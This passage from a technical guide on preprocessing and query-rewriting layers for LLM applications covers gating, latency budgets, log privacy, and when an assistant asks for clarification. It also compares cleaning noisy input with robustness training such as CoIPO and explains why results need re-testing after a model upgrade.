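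Instructions to the rewriter can reduce damage before the checks run, but they can't replace the gate or the program that checks the result. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, a prompt that encouraged the rewriter to expand and clarify freely harmed 42% of the finance queries, and one that required it to keep all technical terms still harmed nearly a quarter.

The time limit should reflect how long users will wait, and the developer should look at the slowest messages as well as the average. mRewriter-R1 took a median of about 4.2 seconds for a single question, so a two-second limit would delay most messages by two seconds and improve almost none of them, because the application would usually fall back to the raw text. A spending limit can work the same way, with the application sending raw text once the layer has used up its daily budget.

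Logs of raw messages may contain names and health details, so they need the same protection as any patient record, and a deletion date. Their main use is replay, in which a developer runs the old messages through a new version of the layer and compares the results.

### Asking the user

If the user's meaning is unclear, asking is often better than guessing. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) sets two conditions for a good clarified question: it must have a single answer and preserve the original meaning. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" is ambiguous because there are several adaptations, and naming the 1967 film resolves it. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has a single answer, but it changes the meaning. A rewriter can meet both conditions and still choose the wrong film if it doesn't ask the user.

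The wording of the question to the user matters too. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can set against future tax) from a table that covers two years. One model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. A model trained to ask useful questions asked which period the user meant, then correctly answered 73,260. Its training rewarded questions whose replies moved a second, unchanged model closer to the right answer. This is one selected example, but the lesson is easy to apply. For the warfarin message, "What dose do you normally take?" is much more useful than "Could you give me more details?"

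Developers can't assume that a model will ask for clarification without being told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones, reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also usually let ambiguous language pass, mostly when the speaker seemed to have been vague for efficiency. When they did ask, they had often already acted and wanted to check the result. Models designed for reasoning asked more often than other models.

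Asking about every ambiguity would annoy users for little benefit. A simple rule is to ask when the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of asking. Suppose a corrector assigns a 95% probability to its guess at a drug name, and a mistake is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question. The expected harm of guessing is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times the harm of asking, so the assistant should ask. For "tmrw", the chance of a mistake is so small that asking would be pointless.

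A lighter option is to show users the processed message and let them correct it. This suits dictation and translation, where users may not know that the text has changed. Many people will probably approve a fluent version without reading it closely, so the display should highlight the changed words and doses.

### A stronger model or a more tolerant one

The money for a layer could be spent on something else, such as a better model. In the example, a model that raised accuracy by half a percentage point across all messages would give 500 more correct answers, a larger gain than the gated layer's. A reasoning model may also reduce the need for spelling correction, as it did in Hu and colleagues' tests.

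Researchers have long disagreed about whether to clean noisy text or train the model to tolerate it. Sun (2019), in *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, argued for cleaning, because retraining is expensive and affects performance on clean text. In one of Sun's examples, Google Translate turned "there is a fat dack swimming in the leake" into a Chinese sentence about a fat person. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) compared a grammar corrector with training on noisy text and found that each was better in some settings.

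Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, make the case for training. They argue that external clean-up adds cost and delay, that errors accumulate from one stage to the next until the result no longer matches what the user wanted, and that the model itself remains as fragile as before. Their method, CoIPO, trains a model on pairs of clean and noisy prompts with the same correct answer. For each pair, it compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words of that answer:

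loss = difference(noisy prompt, clean prompt) − difference(noisy prompt, unrelated prompt)

The "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training lowers the loss, so the model learns to treat the noisy prompt like its clean version. The second term discourages it from treating all prompts alike.

They tested the method on five classification tasks with typos, word swaps, random strings and irrelevant sentences in the prompt. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

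| Training | Clean prompts | Average drop with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary training on noisy prompts | 77.9 | 1.4 |
| COIN, an earlier contrastive method | 82.9 | 1.8 |
| CoIPO | 83.9 | 0.5 |

CoIPO produced the highest accuracy and the smallest drop. However, most of its advantage over the untrained model is an 8.6-point gain on clean prompts, which suggests that the model mainly got better at the tasks. About 3 points of the advantage reflect tolerance to noise.

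Surprisingly, typos lowered the accuracy of the untrained 72-billion-parameter model by 12.3 points, from 84.2% to 71.9%, but that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model by only 3.1. A bigger model is not always a substitute for a preprocessing layer. Ordinary training on noisy prompts recovered almost all of the accuracy the larger model had lost, so a developer could try that before a more complicated method.

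Yang and colleagues also compared CoIPO with two systems that improve prompts before the model reads them. BATprompt averaged 73.4% on noisy prompts and added 16 seconds per sample, while PromptAgent averaged 39.6% and took over an hour. These results are weak evidence about clean-up layers in general, because both systems search for a better-performing prompt and the paper doesn't test an ordinary spelling corrector. CoIPO's model had also trained on similar tasks, which gave it an advantage unrelated to noise. The caption of the PromptAgent comparison names a single task, but the CoIPO figures are averages over all five. On that task alone, CoIPO scored 77.6%, still far ahead of PromptAgent.

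Training a model to tolerate noisy messages can have side effects. CoIPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 70.1% to 74.4% but lowered its programming score from 35.6% to 32.8%. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on spoken-style questions made a model worse on written ones. Developers also need access to a model's weights to train it, and may have to repeat the training for each new model. A layer works with any model, and the developer can turn it off at once if it causes trouble.

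### After a model upgrade

A layer that helps one model can worsen the results of the model that replaces it. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that every rewriting technique it tried lowered the results of the strongest search model, while weaker models often improved with at least one. The paper suggests that rewrites may add wrong or unnecessary information, or make queries less like those in the model's training data.

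This can happen without any change to the layer. Suppose the developer in the example replaces the model with one that answers 95% of clean messages and 94% of noisy ones correctly. The repair rate is still one half, the gate is the same, and the damage rate is 1% on all messages.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by noise | 1,000 | 100 |
| Answers repaired | 400 | 40 |
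| Clean answers spoiled | 16 | 17 |
| Noisy answers spoiled | 64 | 75 |
| Net change | +320 | −52 |

The new model needs the layer's repairs less often, and the layer can spoil more answers that the model would otherwise get right. Users would still notice an improvement after the upgrade, so this harm would be easy to miss. To find it, the developer has to run the new model on the same messages with and without the layer, because comparing the new system only with the old one would not separate the layer's effect from the model's improvement.

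The developer should repeat this test after a change to any component, including the translator, the spelling dictionary and the software that runs the model. In Kübler and colleagues' study, one compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%, apparently because of a bug in the software running it. A weekly test will also raise false alarms, so it's best to confirm a significant result on new messages before acting on it.

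Between tests, the logs can give early warning. The developer should track these figures for each language:

- The share of messages that the gate passes. A sudden rise may mean that a new product name is missing from the dictionary.
- The share that fall back to raw text, and the reason.
- How often users rephrase a question or reject a correction.
- The delay for the slowest 5% of messages.

These figures don't show whether the answers are right, so someone also has to compare a random sample of processed messages with the raw ones. If a step no longer fixes more than it damages for a particular language or task, the developer should turn it off there and keep the raw messages for the next test.
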